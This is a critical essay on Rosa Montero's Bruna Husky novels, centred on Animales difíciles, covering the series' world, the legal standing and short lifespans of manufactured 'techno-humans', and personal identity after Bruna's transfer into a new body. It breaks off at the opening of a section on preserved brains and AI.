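# Rosa Montero's Animales difíciles: artificial persons in the last Bruna Husky novel

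## The novel, its author and the world of 2111

Rosa Montero's *Animales difíciles* (2025), or "Difficult Animals", is a Spanish novel, part science fiction and part detective story, about an android private investigator in Madrid in 2111. It is the last of four books about the investigator, Bruna Husky. Bruna is a techno-human, a person of flesh and blood rather than a machine, who came out of a laboratory as an adult with an invented past in her memory and ten years to live. People like her are commonly called "replicants", or "reps" for short, often as an insult. By this book she has changed bodies, and her investigation takes her from a company that keeps the brains of the rich alive in tanks to another that leads the world in artificial intelligence. Outside crime fiction, the novel is interesting largely for what these inventions imply about death, legal standing and identity in manufactured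 persons.

Seix Barral, an imprint of the Planeta group, published the 368-page first edition in January 2025. *Editions of Animales difíciles*, on the reader-run catalogue Bookrastinating, gives the date as 15 January. On the copyright page, the publisher forbids using the text to train artificial intelligence.

The three earlier volumes are *Lágrimas en la lluvia* (2011), *El peso del corazón* (2015) and *Los tiempos del odio* (2018). Only the first two are available in English. Lilit Žekulin Thwaites translated them for Amazon Crossing as *Tears in Rain* (2012) and *Weight of the Heart* (2016), according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Montero, Rosa*. Fantastic Fiction's *Rosa Montero*, a catalogue that includes a Montero translation from as recently as April 2026, lists no English version of the third or fourth. At least one bookselling site, READO, lists the last novel as *Animales Difíciles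 (Novela de Ciencia Ficción) / Difficult Animals (a Sci-Fi Novel)*, but this appears to be the Spanish book with an English description. Myriam Chirousse translated the first three novels into French for the publisher Métailié between 2013 and 2019, according to the French national library's bibliography, the BnF's *Rosa Montero* (2022).

Each book covers a separate case. In the first, replicants die in fits of murderous madness while someone unknown alters the Central Archives of the Earth to rewrite history. (The blurb of the French paperback, *Des larmes sous la pluie*, dates this to 2119, which cannot be right if the second book is set in 2109, as the reviewer Jean-Luc Rivera says, and the last in 2111.) The second, according to Seix Barral's sheet for *El peso del corazón* (2015), begins with a job that looks simple and turns into a case of international corruption. In the third, terrorists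 who behead a hostage every day have kidnapped Paul Lizard, the police inspector to whom Bruna is attached, and she has to find him in time. L'Écran fantastique's review, *Le temps de la haine*, rates it above the other two.

### From avatar to heroine

Montero was born in Madrid in 1951, studied journalism and psychology, and has worked for the newspaper *El País* since 1976. She published her first novel in 1979 and in 2017 won Spain's national prize for letters, which honours a whole career. Most of her fiction is not about the future. She wrote fantasy before the Bruna Husky novels, beginning with *Temblor* (1990), in which a mist gradually devours the world, but that book stayed little known, according to Femme Actuelle Jeux (2017). *Lágrimas en la lluvia*, by contrast, sold more than forty thousand copies in Spain alone and became a graphic novel. In *Human and Nonhuman Intersections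 in Rosa Montero's Bruna Husky Novels*, Irene Sanz (2017) attributes Montero's late start in science fiction to the genre's low profile in Spain, and thinks her popularity has since raised that profile.

Before the novels, "Bruna Husky" was the name of Montero's avatar in Second Life, an online virtual world whose users move about in bodies of their own design. This origin suits a character who will end up in a body she does not recognise. Montero began to imagine her on paper in 2007, as Inés Martín Rodrigo recounts in *Interview with Rosa Montero*, written for the newspaper El Periódico. Montero has also called Bruna the heroine with whom she has most in common, according to America Reads Spanish, in *Rosa Montero releases "Los tiempos de odio" (Times of Hatred)*. This likeness is relevant when the detective broods over how many days she has left.

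### What the series takes from *Blade Runner*

The title of the first novel comes from the best-known speech in Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982). Roy Batty, a replicant at the end of his short life, says that everything he has seen will be lost "like tears in rain". Neither the line nor the word "replicant" appears in Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), the novel on which the film is based. Montero draws on both works, but more on the film.

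Montero changes what she borrows from the film, in which a detective named Rick Deckard hunts down runaway replicants who have four years to live and want more. In *Prosopografía y etopeya en el personaje de Bruna Husky de Rosa Montero*, a study of the gap between how Bruna looks and how she behaves, Carlos Cuadra (2022) observes that she combines the replicant Batty with the detective Deckard. Replicants are also better off in Montero's world, where they are pariahs but no longer slaves. Those built for combat leave the service after two years and must earn a living, which is how Bruna becomes an investigator.

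Cuadra points to another difference, which matters more for the question of rights. *Blade Runner* has no politicians, only corporations, replicants and police, and Batty can only plead with his maker or kill him. Bruna lives in a constitutional democracy, the United States of the Earth, with a government and a constitutional court. She has a legal position that others can respect, evade or take away, so Montero can write about discrimination, whereas the film had to be about escape.

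Montero takes the animals from Dick. In his novel most real animals have died out, and examiners tell androids from humans by testing whether they feel empathy for other creatures. Sanz shows that Montero reverses this, since replicants identify with animals most readily in her books. In *Lágrimas en la lluvia* Bruna keeps going back to see Melba, a polar bear in a Madrid pavilion. Bioengineers made Melba from stored genetic material after all the polar bears had drowned, using much the same technique that produces techno-humans, and she and Bruna are about the same age. Humans in the first two novels talk of exterminating reps like rats or mad dogs. Sanz was writing before the last two books, but Bruna still identifies with animals in *Animales difíciles*, where she thinks of her change of body as going from panther to squirrel.

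### The last case

The first chapter is dated 22 January 2111 and follows a petty thief to an industrial estate on the edge of Madrid at five in the morning. A boss he calls Máster has lent him a military cape that bends light and a ball of soft silicone that opens locks. The cape hides him from the guard, a combat rep whom he considers one of the "monsters" that take work from humans. He finds a warehouse in which hundreds of human brains float in tanks, sets up a holographic banner with the words "O todos o ninguno" (all or none) in letters that drip blood, and presses the ball to the control console. The tanks empty onto the floor. His own limbs start to stiffen, and a minute and a half later he is dead too, from a paralysis that the chapter does not explain.

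The slogan belongs to the todistas, a clandestine movement that fights for equality and against the privileges of money. Eva Cosculluela reports in her Heraldo de Aragón review, *El mundo de mañana* (2025), that they claim responsibility for the attack. But in the opening chapter, the thief who carried the banner thinks the slogan is idiotic and wants to have what nobody else has. He knows that Máster wants everyone to be free to have their brain preserved, but he cannot see why anyone would care. Máster's own motives remain open.

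The warehouse belongs to Eternal, a large technology company, and Bruna takes the job of finding out what happened. According to the publisher's summary, the clues lead her to a journalist who has been following one of the attackers. Then people involved in the affair start to disappear, and she and Lizard fall into a trap laid by a frightening criminal intelligence. Cosculluela adds that the trail leads to Minerva, the leading company in technology and artificial intelligence, which dominates the world. Bruna has to investigate without the two-metre body and colossal strength of her earlier cases, because she is now a calculation rep, small and weak but with a prodigious memory.

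### A world state whose leader does not believe in it

The United States of the Earth was already in trouble in the earlier novels. Global warming had raised the sea by two metres and flooded 18 per cent of the Earth's surface. Power companies sold clean air until the constitutional court stopped them, and the districts with good air then introduced a residence tax that the poor could not pay. Sanz argues that the real frontiers here are economic. Families who enter the clean zones illegally are called "moths". The Retiro in Madrid is still a "lung park" in the first chapter of the last book, and the thief has his banner delivered there.

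Montero's characters disagree about whether such a state deserves defending. In *El peso del corazón*, Mikael, a mathematician who has given up his university chair for drugs, finds the ultranationalists irrational but says he understands them, because the world government is so hypocritical and so remote from what people need. Yiannis, an archivist and friend of Bruna's, grants that the system is disgusting. But he tells her that it is the only democracy in the known universe, since the alien peoples live under aristocrats or dictators and the two artificial states orbiting the Earth are totalitarian. Cuadra sides with Mikael and regards Bruna's loyalty to the system as a dogma she needs to go on being its detective.

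By 2111 something like Mikael's disgust has prevailed. A populist named Dong governs the United States of the Earth after a covert coup. He is a "retronational", meaning that he does not believe in the union he heads and wants the old borders back. Cosculluela's *La furia de vivir*, a longer review in the magazine *Turia*, adds that large corporations rule covertly, disinformation makes citizens easy to manipulate, and money is the only real power. As he puts on the cape, the thief likewise reflects that the world goes to whoever has the most money and equipment, and that bravery and effort count for nothing.

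Montero is open about the models. In an interview with Laura Garcia Higueras (2025) for elDiario.es, she said that democracy is suffering a crisis of credibility worldwide, and she called Elon Musk's interview on X with the leader of the German far right frightening. She said that false news travels much faster than true news, and that corrections reach only a small share of those who believed it. She also said that powerful people exploit lonely adolescents who want to belong to something, a subject she had taken up in *Los tiempos del odio*. The thief, desperate to impress a boss who treats him with contempt, looks like another of their recruits.

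### Reception, and Montero's claim to realism

The reviews of the last novel were warm. Cosculluela admires its pace and language and calls it a memorable farewell to the character. Marta Marne's review for El Periódico, *Literary (Marta Marne) review of 'Animales difíciles', by Rosa Montero*, starts from the two epigraphs, which she thinks could not be more significant. They are the opening of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* and a warning by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that creating something cleverer than oneself is a basic evolutionary error. Martín Rodrigo finds the book in many ways the darkest and most political of the four, but also luminous. The newspaper praise on the jacket concerns the series as a whole, so it is not evidence of how this novel was received.

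Critics have been harsher about the earlier volumes. Cuadra quotes a 2015 piece in El País's literary supplement by Jordi Costa, who liked Montero's lack of embarrassment about popular fiction but thought the books worked better as crime novels than as science fiction. He complained that Bruna thinks like a twentieth-century social democrat rather than an enigma of the twenty-second century. Cuadra objects that Bruna, beneath her muscular, masculine exterior, remains subordinate to Lizard through an old-fashioned ideal of romantic love, which makes her an interesting but failed attempt at an independent woman.

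Montero might accept Costa's description and deny that it is a fault. She told Garcia Higueras that the Bruna books are the most realistic she has written, and that they are not dystopias because their world is like ours and no worse. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the drowned coasts and the tax on breathable air, and L'Écran fantastique's reviewer called the setting dystopian. Her claim is more convincing as a remark about people. She went on to say that she writes about who we are and the darkness we carry, and years earlier she had described science fiction as a powerful metaphorical tool for talking about the human condition. Her techno-humans accordingly have human minds, fears and loves. They are set apart because they are manufactured, they die on a fixed date and their neighbours despise them. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from the novels about how a society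 treats persons it has made, but rather less about what a truly alien mind would be like.

Montero parted from Bruna with some regret, and told Garcia Higueras that she might return to the character in a book of short stories. There is no sign of one yet. Her novel of September 2026, *Un día en la vida de Clarita*, is about a 65-year-old bank clerk on her last day at work. In an interview that Diario de Cultura reprinted as *Rosa Montero* (2026), Montero says she had to put aside the book she was writing at the time because of this character.

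## Techno-humans: a ten-year life and their standing in law

A techno-human begins as stem cells in a laboratory. The cells grow at an accelerated rate into a body almost identical to a human one. The person who emerges after fourteen months is physically and mentally twenty-five years old, with memories of a childhood that never happened. Montero gives most of these details in an article for the Central Archives that Yiannis is editing near the start of *Lágrimas en la lluvia*. Humans and techno-humans run the laboratories, or "gestation plants", in equal shares. A joint committee decides how many people to make each year and for what work: calculation, combat, exploration, mining, administration or construction.

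Gestation is expensive, so every techno-human owes the manufacturer up to two years' work in the speciality the company built them for. After that they receive a modest sum, the "settlement pay", and are free to live as they like for the roughly eight years they have left. At around thirty-five their cells start to divide much faster, and a painful, incurable cancer-like process called Total Techno Tumor, or TTT, kills them within weeks. Ramón García (2024) recounts in *Tears in Rain by Rosa Montero* that Bruna stayed with her boyfriend Merlín while he died of it.

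Techno-humans are flesh and blood, although words like "android" suggest machinery and David Hebblethwaite's review in Strange Horizons calls the replicants of the first novel robots. Their obvious outward difference from humans is a vertical pupil like a cat's. They may contain some metal, since Konstantinova (2017), in *Posthumanism in Rosa Montero's Lágrimas en la lluvia*, notes that crematoria sell the metallic parts of dead replicants to people who need artificial limbs. But TTT is a disease of living tissue, and a techno-human is much closer to a person with a fatal inherited illness than to a computer program.

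According to Yiannis's article, the ten-year lifespan is the longest the engineers have managed so far, not a safety device. The early models lived only about five years.

### The war and the settlement

The first techno-humans were slaves with no rights. The Brazilian company Vitae developed them in 2053 to withstand the harsh conditions of mining colonies on Mars and on Saturn's moons Titan and Enceladus, and sold them under the name Homolab. Buyers soon also put them to work in mines on Earth and on deep-sea farms. By 2057 there were four lines, for mining, calculation, combat and pleasure. The pleasure line later became illegal.

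In 2060 a platoon of combat replicants went to Enceladus to put down a revolt by replicant miners. The soldiers joined the miners and killed every human in the colony. The revolt spread into a war that lasted sixteen months. The replicants had fewer fighters, but on average they were stronger, tougher and cleverer. In 2061 Gabriel Morlay, a replicant philosopher and social reformer, took over the leadership and proposed a truce.

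One human faction wanted to refuse all concessions and keep fighting the rebel replicants, who would soon have died out. Other humans campaigned for a settlement, and their opponents called them *chuparreps*, roughly "rep-suckers". The campaign helped bring about a settlement, and it also helped that the rebels had captured several production lines and were making more replicants. In February 2062 the two sides signed the Moon Pact, which gave the rebels a set of rights in exchange for peace. Morlay had died a few days earlier, at the end of his lifespan.

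Techno-humans gained further rights gradually, amid riots in Dublin, Chicago and Nairobi. The constitution of 2098 gave them the same rights as humans. It also introduced "techno-human" as the official alternative to "replicant", although the activists of the Radical Replicant Movement use the old word with pride.

Yiannis's article leaves open whether anyone should be making techno-humans at all. Some people argue that creating them as slave labour was wrong from the start and that production should stop. Techno-humans consider this proposal genocidal. Morlay answered that they are a new species and, like every living thing, want to go on living.

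### Equal rights and daily treatment

Sanz writes that androids lack the rights that humans have on Earth, whereas Konstantinova says that they won equal civil rights but are still second-class citizens. The constitution supports Konstantinova. Sanz's most concrete example is that androids may not travel to Cosmos or Labari, but these are the two states in orbit, which have their own laws. The large exception to equality is that techno-humans, unlike humans, are born legally owing a company two years of work.

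The first chapter of *Lágrimas en la lluvia* shows how people get round the constitution. When Bruna's neighbour, also a replicant, tears out her own eye, the emergency service hangs up because Bruna cannot give an insurance number. She then calls the Samaritans, a charity that treats the uninsured but, as everyone knows, puts humans first. The man on the line asks whether the patient is human or techno-human. Bruna replies that the question is unconstitutional, and realises at once that she has given him the answer.

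Worse, Bruna half agrees with them. If a service cannot treat everyone, it may be sensible to prefer a woman who could live another fifty years to one who may have only a few months. Doctors could apply this rule without hating replicants, and replicants would still nearly always come last. Their short lifespan makes a respectable principle of triage discriminatory, and it is hard to see how a constitutional court could correct this without a cure for TTT.

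Ramón García reports that replicants make up fifteen per cent of the population, but the search for a cure for TTT receives less than one per cent of the medical research budget. Because TTT kills every replicant by about thirty-five, it has a stronger claim to funding in line with their share of the population than a single disease normally would. Konstantinova mentions rumours that TTT would be treatable if the government invested more. Ramón García says scientists neglect it because the research would not be profitable. He adds that for Bruna the worst discrimination is by the powerful against the wretched, human or not.

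Many of the other slights are social. Sex between humans and reps was once illegal and is now legal but frowned upon. In *El peso del corazón*, Bruna attends a human funeral and finds no other reps inside, though twenty combat reps are waiting at the door as bodyguards. When reps die, they often go to the crematorium with nobody to mourn them. Pardo-Fernández (2017), in *Los límites de la otredad en Lágrimas en la lluvia*, picks out a scene in which Bruna thinks a hotel is about to turn her away and imagines an Earth where reps may not enter hotels or ride on the same trams as humans. She then remembers that discrimination between species is *still* illegal, a wording that suggests the protection might not last.

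Some humans want to change the law. The Human Supremacist Party accuses the government of being *chuparreps*. Its leader, Hericio, says he pities reps as monsters that humans created out of arrogance and greed. According to Konstantinova, such radicals want internment camps for reps and an immediate end to their production. Others are milder but still unwelcoming. One character assures Bruna that he doesn't want anyone lynched, but asks why the reps can't go away and build a floating world of their own.

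This hostility has survived into *Animales difíciles*. When the thief in the first chapter grumbles about job-stealing "monsters", he is using Hericio's word. He has been a petty thief all his life, so a rep is unlikely ever to have taken a job from him, and the guard is only checking readings. Standing invisible in front of her, he enjoys the thought that she does not know there is "a person" under her nose, as if he were the only person there. He also dismisses the slogan on his own banner as something for silly progressives and *chuparreps*, an insult that is by then about fifty years old. He is only one character, and a foolish one, but Montero presents these opinions as clichés he has picked up rather than ideas of his own.

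### Counting the days

*Lágrimas en la lluvia* opens with Bruna waking up and remembering that she is going to die, though not yet. She has four years, three months and twenty-nine days left. De Sena (2024), in *La vida después del Antropoceno*, finds that the novel repeats this countdown more than ten times. On 1 February 2109 she has four years, three months and ten days left, which would put her death in May 2113.

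Other techno-humans also fear death. Pablo Nopal, who used to write their artificial memories and who hates being alive, likes their company because they are all desperate to keep living. But De Sena thinks the others worry less than Bruna, and the daily countdown seems to be her own habit.

Bruna's count is also more precise than the timing of the disease. TTT sets in at "more or less" thirty-five and kills some weeks later. Near the end of the first novel, Bruna learns that some reps have lived far longer, twenty years in the passage Pardo-Fernández quotes and up to three decades according to Ramón García. She tells herself that the old count is no longer valid, and she feels vertigo rather than relief. Pardo-Fernández thinks this uncertainty brings her closer to humans, who know they will die but can usually treat death as something distant.

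Bruna goes back to counting the time she has left, and at the end of *El peso del corazón* she still gives the figure to the day. In the last novel, after her change of body has reset the count, she knows exactly which day she will die and finds it hard to accept, according to the review in Heraldo (2025). Perhaps she finds an uncertain date easier to live with than no date at all.

Sanz argues that Bruna finds it hard to form deep bonds with others because she knows when she will have to leave them. Merlín's death must also be part of the reason, since it taught her what loving another rep involves. Still, her defences weaken in the first two books. She is rough at first with Bartolo, a greedy alien pet, but grows fond of him. She takes charge of Gabi, a girl dying of radiation poisoning, and accepts a dangerous mission to pay for her treatment. She also meets Clara Husky, another rep of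 the same model, who dies saving her and calls her "sister". Afterwards Bruna takes some comfort in thinking that there will be more Huskys, and wonders whether humans feel something similar when they look at their children.

The oddest use of the countdown comes at the end of the second novel. Bruna, who lost an arm and now has an excellent bionic one, rings her friend Mirari, a violinist who needs a better artificial arm than she can afford. Bruna tells her that she will inherit the arm in three years, eight months and thirty days. Konstantinova reads this as a countdown of transformation, because part of Bruna will help somebody else to live out a dream. Few humans could promise a bequest for a particular day, since most of us don't know when we will die.

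As an experience, Bruna's mortality seems more intense than ours but not different in kind. A human with a terminal illness may know roughly how long is left and may count the days, and anyone can avoid attachments for fear of loss. De Sena draws on the philosopher Julián Marías to argue that death matters in proportion to how much of a person one is, so Bruna's torment is itself a sign of her humanity.

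Techno-humans' early death is a different kind of injustice from ordinary human mortality, because somebody is to blame for it. Every year a committee decides to make more of them, knowing that they will die at about thirty-five, and the society that benefits from their work spends very little on keeping them alive. The blame is not simple to assign, because techno-humans also sit on the committee and would regard an end to production as extermination.

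### Who the techno-humans stand for

Academic critics have mostly read the techno-humans as standing for people or animals that our own societies exclude. The studies discussed here are all about the earlier novels. Pardo-Fernández compares the treatment of reps with the segregation of black people and Mexicans in the United States, apartheid in South Africa, and the position of African and Asian migrants in the European Union. Cuadra, following the critic Pilar Martínez Quiroga, reads Bruna's status as a replicant as a metaphor for being a woman, since replicants work more and better than humans but have less wealth and power. Because of the link with animals, Sanz speaks of "speciesism", or prejudice in favour of one's own species.

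They disagree most clearly about a scene in which Bruna wakes up beside Maio, a refugee from another planet, and is disgusted to have slept with a "bicho", a creature. Later she lets him stay with her, and reflects that monsters are a little less monstrous when they are together. Konstantinova sees Bruna overcoming a prejudice and taking a first step towards the mixed family of humans, reps and aliens that she has gathered by the end of the second book. Pardo-Fernández thinks that Bruna cannot fully face having broken the taboo and finds release only with Lizard, a human man, so that the old order survives under a politically correct surface.

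Konstantinova concludes that Montero calls for personal change rather than political action, and De Sena reaches a similar conclusion. Bruna's character gives this reading some support, since she distrusts all political groups and accuses the Radical Replicant Movement of playing the victim. But the reading fits badly with the history in Yiannis's article. Replicants gained their freedom through a revolt, a treaty and a constitution, and their control of the factories mattered at least as much as any change of heart. Bruna's friends are devoted to her, but their devotion will not fund research into TTT.

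Hebblethwaite, in Strange Horizons, doubts that the first novel has this much depth. He finds Bruna's personality flat and the treatment of memory and identity superficial. He may be right about the execution, but the situation Montero invented is more unusual than the comparison with human minorities suggests.

The comparison explains a lot. Resentment over jobs, a slur that some of its targets adopt with pride, illegal discrimination that everybody tolerates and the suggestion that a whole people should move elsewhere all have human precedents. But it leaves out the effect of being manufactured with such a short lifespan. The hardliners of 2061 could plan to win by waiting, because a generation of replicants lasted five years. Even in 2111, a ban on production would remove nearly all techno-humans within about a decade, without anyone having to kill them. A movement whose members all die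 so young must also keep replacing its leaders, as Morlay's did within days of its greatest success.

The comparison also obscures one serious position. A person could respect every living techno-human and still think it wrong to create people who will owe two years of labour and die at thirty-five, whereas we would rightly take a call for no more migrants' children as hatred. Hericio's pity is a nasty version of this position. Morlay's reply is strong, but it concerns those who already exist, and it is less clear what anyone owes to the techno-humans the committee has not yet ordered.

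## Bruna Husky's second body and who she is

At the end of *Los tiempos del odio*, Bruna frees Lizard from his kidnappers but loses her body. Cosculluela writes in Heraldo de Aragón that a powerful poison nearly killed Bruna, and that her rescuers transplanted her memories and her "rational, emotional and sensory" information into a new body. In *La furia de vivir*, Cosculluela adds that the treatment was experimental and that the archivist Yiannis devised it. In Cuadra's account, Bruna actually dies, and a corporation loads her memory chips into a newly made replicant. The accounts are compatible, since Yiannis could have had the idea but probably didn't have a body to put her in.

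Bruna's new body gives her a photographic memory and prodigious intelligence, but she used to be a panther and finds the squirrel's body "disappointing, light and tiny". She badly misses her old reflexes, which let her see an attack coming and respond within half a second.

As a small calculation rep, she probably no longer frightens people either. Jéromine François (2025), in *Los arquetipos femeninos en Lágrimas en la lluvia, de Rosa Montero*, quotes a passage in which strangers flinch at Bruna's shaven head and at the tattoo that circles her whole body, a thin black line down the front and up the back. People despise her too, but Bruna counts their fear among the few advantages of being different. Her new body still has the vertical pupils of a techno-human, so she can still expect their contempt.

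### About seventeen years

The transfer also gave Bruna a new ten-year term. She had lived almost seven years in her old body, so her total lifespan should be about seventeen years, nearly seven more than she would otherwise have had. By her countdown in the first novel, the old body would have lasted until May 2113. The transfer therefore probably took place in the months before May 2110, and the new body should fail around the start of 2120.

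Cuadra, writing before the last novel came out, took the ending of the third to mean that Bruna would live forever, her mind moving from one body to the next. In *Animales difíciles*, however, the new body has its own date of death, and Bruna can hardly count on a second experiment.

In *Vidas virtuales, memorias postizas*, a paper on the first novel, Dale Pratt had already considered whether reps could become immortal by recording their memories and having them implanted in a new version of themselves. Pratt thought the novel ruled this out, perhaps for technical reasons and certainly for ethical and economic ones, since no rep could save enough for a new body in a world where even clean air is for sale. Bruna has got past the technical obstacle, but most other reps presumably still couldn't afford a new body.

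### A childhood written by somebody else

Putting memories into an adult body is common in Montero's world, because every techno-human starts life that way. According to Pratt, the makers implant about five hundred scenes of childhood and family life because research has found that androids with a past are more stable and get on better with humans. Memory writers compose the scenes, and Cosculluela takes their profession as a tribute to novelists.

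*El universo poshumano de Lágrimas en la lluvia*, by Juan Carlos Martín, describes the "Scene of Revelation", set at the age of fourteen, in which techno-humans learn that their whole past is a fiction. An Artificial Memory Law of 2101 regulates the trade in memories, but dealers sell illegal extra ones, which users shoot up their noses with a kind of gun. In the first novel, the neighbour who tears out her own eye believes she is human because an implanted false memory has wiped out the Scene of Revelation. When Bruna tells her to look at her eyes in the mirror, the neighbour thinks it is a trick.

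Bruna's memory writer was Pablo Nopal. He believes that memory is the basis of identity, and in a passage François quotes he calls himself the "little private god" of hundreds of beings. Most techno-humans remember a childhood that never happened, but Nopal gave Bruna a copy of his own. When she finds out, she senses him inside her as a frightened child, and feels both disgust and tenderness.

Unsurprisingly, she distrusts it. She tells a psychologist that her parents' love is a lie and her own affection for them a mirage. The psychologist answers that the affection is real and that everybody invents the past anyway.

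Later in the same novel, her enemies implant the memory of a two-and-a-half-year-old son, Gummy, whom they will supposedly torture unless she kills a crowd of humans with poison gas. Nopal helps her recover her original memories, and she has to destroy her memories of the boy one by one, including the afternoon when he ate an ant. As Martín points out, the illegal memories feel just as real as the official ones, and both are artificial. But beneath the memories of Gummy she finds the death of Merlín, which she lived through and no memory writer composed. The narrator announces that Bruna Husky is fully back only after she reaches this memory.

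### Whether she is still Bruna

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same individual over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* explains that, on a psychological-continuity view, a future being is you if it inherits your mental features, such as your memories, beliefs, preferences and capacity for rational thought. On one simple version, the memory criterion, a past or future person is you if you can now remember an experience she had then, or she can then remember one you are having now.

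A "brute-physical" view of personal identity requires the same body or the same living organism and leaves psychology out. One such view is animalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animalism* (2014) defines as the claim that each of us is an organism of the species *Homo sapiens* and persists as animals do. Morlay thought that techno-humans were a new species, but they are still organisms, so a similar argument should apply to them.

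Bruna survives if personal identity depends on psychological continuity, since the woman in the small body remembers Merlín and Lizard and still has her old loves and fears. If identity depends on the body, the combat rep is dead and a new techno-human has woken up with her memories. On that view, the new techno-human may feel certain that she is Bruna, but she has no more claim to be Bruna than Bruna had to be Nopal.

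That comparison is awkward for the memory criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical man, Charlie, who loses all his memories and receives accurate memories of Guy Fawkes's life. He could be Fawkes brought back to life or Charlie with new memories. Bruna was a similar case from the start, since she remembers Nopal's childhood. If that were enough to make her Nopal, they would be one person, yet they meet, argue and dance together. It is therefore unclear why a copy of Bruna's memories should make the squirrel Bruna.

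Bruna's borrowed childhood is probably not a serious objection to saying that she survives in her second body. Nopal gave her a selection of scenes, and a techno-human knows that such scenes are not her own past. The transfer seems to have carried over her whole mental life, which includes those scenes but also almost seven years that she really lived. To have survived, she only has to be the woman who nursed Merlín and rescued Lizard, and that does not require her ever to have been a child.

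Duplication is a harder problem because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* notes, two future people could both be psychologically continuous with one person living now, and it is hard to see how one person could become two. If Yiannis had found two bodies, or if the poisoned body had recovered after the transfer, two women would have had an equally good claim to be Bruna. Some philosophers add a rule that a person does not survive such branching, but then Bruna's survival depends on nobody having made a second copy, which seems strange. Clara Husky is not an example of this kind of duplication, since she had a life of her own.

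The first novel also gives reason to doubt that any transfer is perfect. According to an article from the Central Archives that Pratt quotes, teleportation always causes some microscopic alteration, so the traveller who arrives is not exactly the one who left. Bruna's alteration is much larger. Still, if microscopic errors were enough to end a person's existence, nobody would survive teleportation, and Montero's characters do not talk about it as death.

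It is fitting that Yiannis devised the treatment, because he relies on memory for his own sense of who he is. In the first novel, he reflects that every cell in his body has been renewed in the forty-nine years since his son died, and that only memory still connects him with the young father he used to be. Even that connection is weakening, and he remembers that young man as he might a close friend from his youth whom he stopped seeing long ago.

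Pratt raises Thomas Reid's objection to John Locke's memory theory of personal identity. A general remembers capturing an enemy standard as a young officer, and the officer remembered being punished as a boy for stealing apples, but the general has forgotten the punishment. The general and the boy are the same person, yet Locke's theory implies that they are not. A theory that allows a chain of overlapping memories can count them as the same person. Bruna hardly needs such a chain, because she remembers her former self much better than Yiannis does his, though her physical change was far more sudden.

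The critics who discuss the transfer mostly assume that Bruna survives it. In *La furia de vivir* Cosculluela says that the treatment allows her to go on living, though transformed, and even Cuadra, who says that she dies, calls it a method of survival. Montero's publisher describes Bruna as "no longer" a combat rep, which suggests that she is the same person who used to be one. These descriptions fit the psychological view, although neither the critics nor the publisher argue for it.

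Bruna wonders which Bruna was the real one, the fast and powerful one or the wise and shrewd one, and how many Brunas live inside her shell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the question "who am I?", which is about the traits that define a person, from the question of whether that person still exists. Bruna's doubts concern the first question. Someone who asks whether she has become a different sort of person already assumes that she has survived.

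Pratt finds an answer to "who am I?" in the first novel, where Bruna says, "I am not my memory, I am my acts and my days." Pratt calls this a performative theory of identity, in which Bruna makes her life as an artist makes a work, through what she does and whom she loves. The theory would suit her well in the last novel, where she can no longer do much of what used to define her. But it doesn't settle whether the combat rep's acts are hers, and a defender of the bodily view would deny that they are.

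### Ageing, and a society unsure of itself

Cosculluela reads the change of body as a metaphor for growing old. People gain wisdom, experience and calm as they age, but they lose strength and speed, and they watch their bodies deteriorate without being able to stop it. Bruna likewise has to accept that there are things she will never do again. Montero, who was in her seventies when the book came out, told Garcia Higueras that it is the most poetic and twilit of the Bruna novels.

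The metaphor fits what Bruna has lost better than what she has gained. Old people acquire their experience over decades, whereas her new intelligence came with the model. She also has more time ahead of her than before the change. In that respect she is more like someone who has survived a serious illness and has to live with an altered body. Cosculluela allows for this, since she also compares the treatment with medical advances that prolong life.

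Montero told Garcia Higueras that Bruna's identity is one of the book's most important themes, and an urgent one today, because people live in a "liquid" society with no fixed points and no longer know who they are. She also raised the question of collective identity, of what we want to be as humans, and she thinks our survival depends on the answer.

This is again mainly a question about character, although the survival of the United States of the Earth is also at risk, with a leader who wants the old borders back. The comparison is limited because Montero is talking about a choice that people can still make, whereas Bruna did not choose to become a squirrel.

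### The dwarf and the giant

The smaller body also matters for a dispute about Bruna as a female character. Cuadra finds her masculine in appearance but subordinate in love, and points out that even her mind was built from a man's memories. Lizard is taller than she is and twice as broad. He gives her information and access to officials, intercepts her phone, hides transmitters in her clothes and repeatedly saves her life. She finally rescues him, but has to die for it.

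Cuadra relies heavily on a story Bruna makes up for Gabi in *El peso del corazón*. In the story, the world is perfect and every being is double, a dwarf riding on a giant's shoulders. The dwarf contributes intelligence and imagination, and the giant contributes serenity, sensuality and courage. When death begins to follow them, the dwarf draws a sea and a boat on a stone, and the drawing comes to life. Death drowns, and the pair escape in the boat. Bruna says that gender did not exist in this world, but Cuadra identifies the dwarf with the woman, who depends on a big man and manages him by being cleverer.

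François explicitly disagrees with Cuadra about the love story. She reads the first novel as a knowing mix of stereotypes (the femme fatale, the video-game heroine Lara Croft, the mother and the chaotic single woman of romantic comedy) that invites readers to enjoy recognising them, without simply mocking them. The scene in which Lizard puts Bruna's lost shoe back on her foot and she feels defenceless clearly alludes to Cinderella. Bruna notices what is happening to her, telling herself that it is not good to let Lizard make her decisions, and finds a "perverse" pleasure in being docile.

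This answers the charge of naivety well, but the charge of subordination less well. A woman can know that she is playing Cinderella and still end up waiting for the prince, and the rescues still happen in François's reading. Cuadra is too hard on the third novel, though, because few readers would have called Lizard submissive if he had died saving Bruna.

In her second body, Bruna has become the dwarf of her own story, small and clever beside a very large policeman. Her abilities can no longer be attributed to a man's muscles. Cuadra could take the change as confirmation of his view, but he objected that a masculine body concealed a traditional woman, and Bruna no longer has a masculine body.

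The change also makes his reading of the story seem less convincing. The old Bruna had at least as much of the giant's courage and sensuality as Lizard, and the new one has the dwarf's intelligence, so she has now been both giant and dwarf. Their heights were never good evidence of whether she and Lizard are equals, which depends on who makes the decisions and who can say no.

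## Preserved brains, superintelligence and Montero's warnings about AI

Unlike Bruna, whose memories moved into a new brain, Eternal's customers keep their old brain and lose the rest of the body. The official name for such a brain is *kéfalo*, from the Greek for "head". The thief in the first chapter thinks the rich use words like this, from dead languages, to put themselves above everyone else. Most people say "flop", which has given them the verb *flopearse*, to have yourself made into one.

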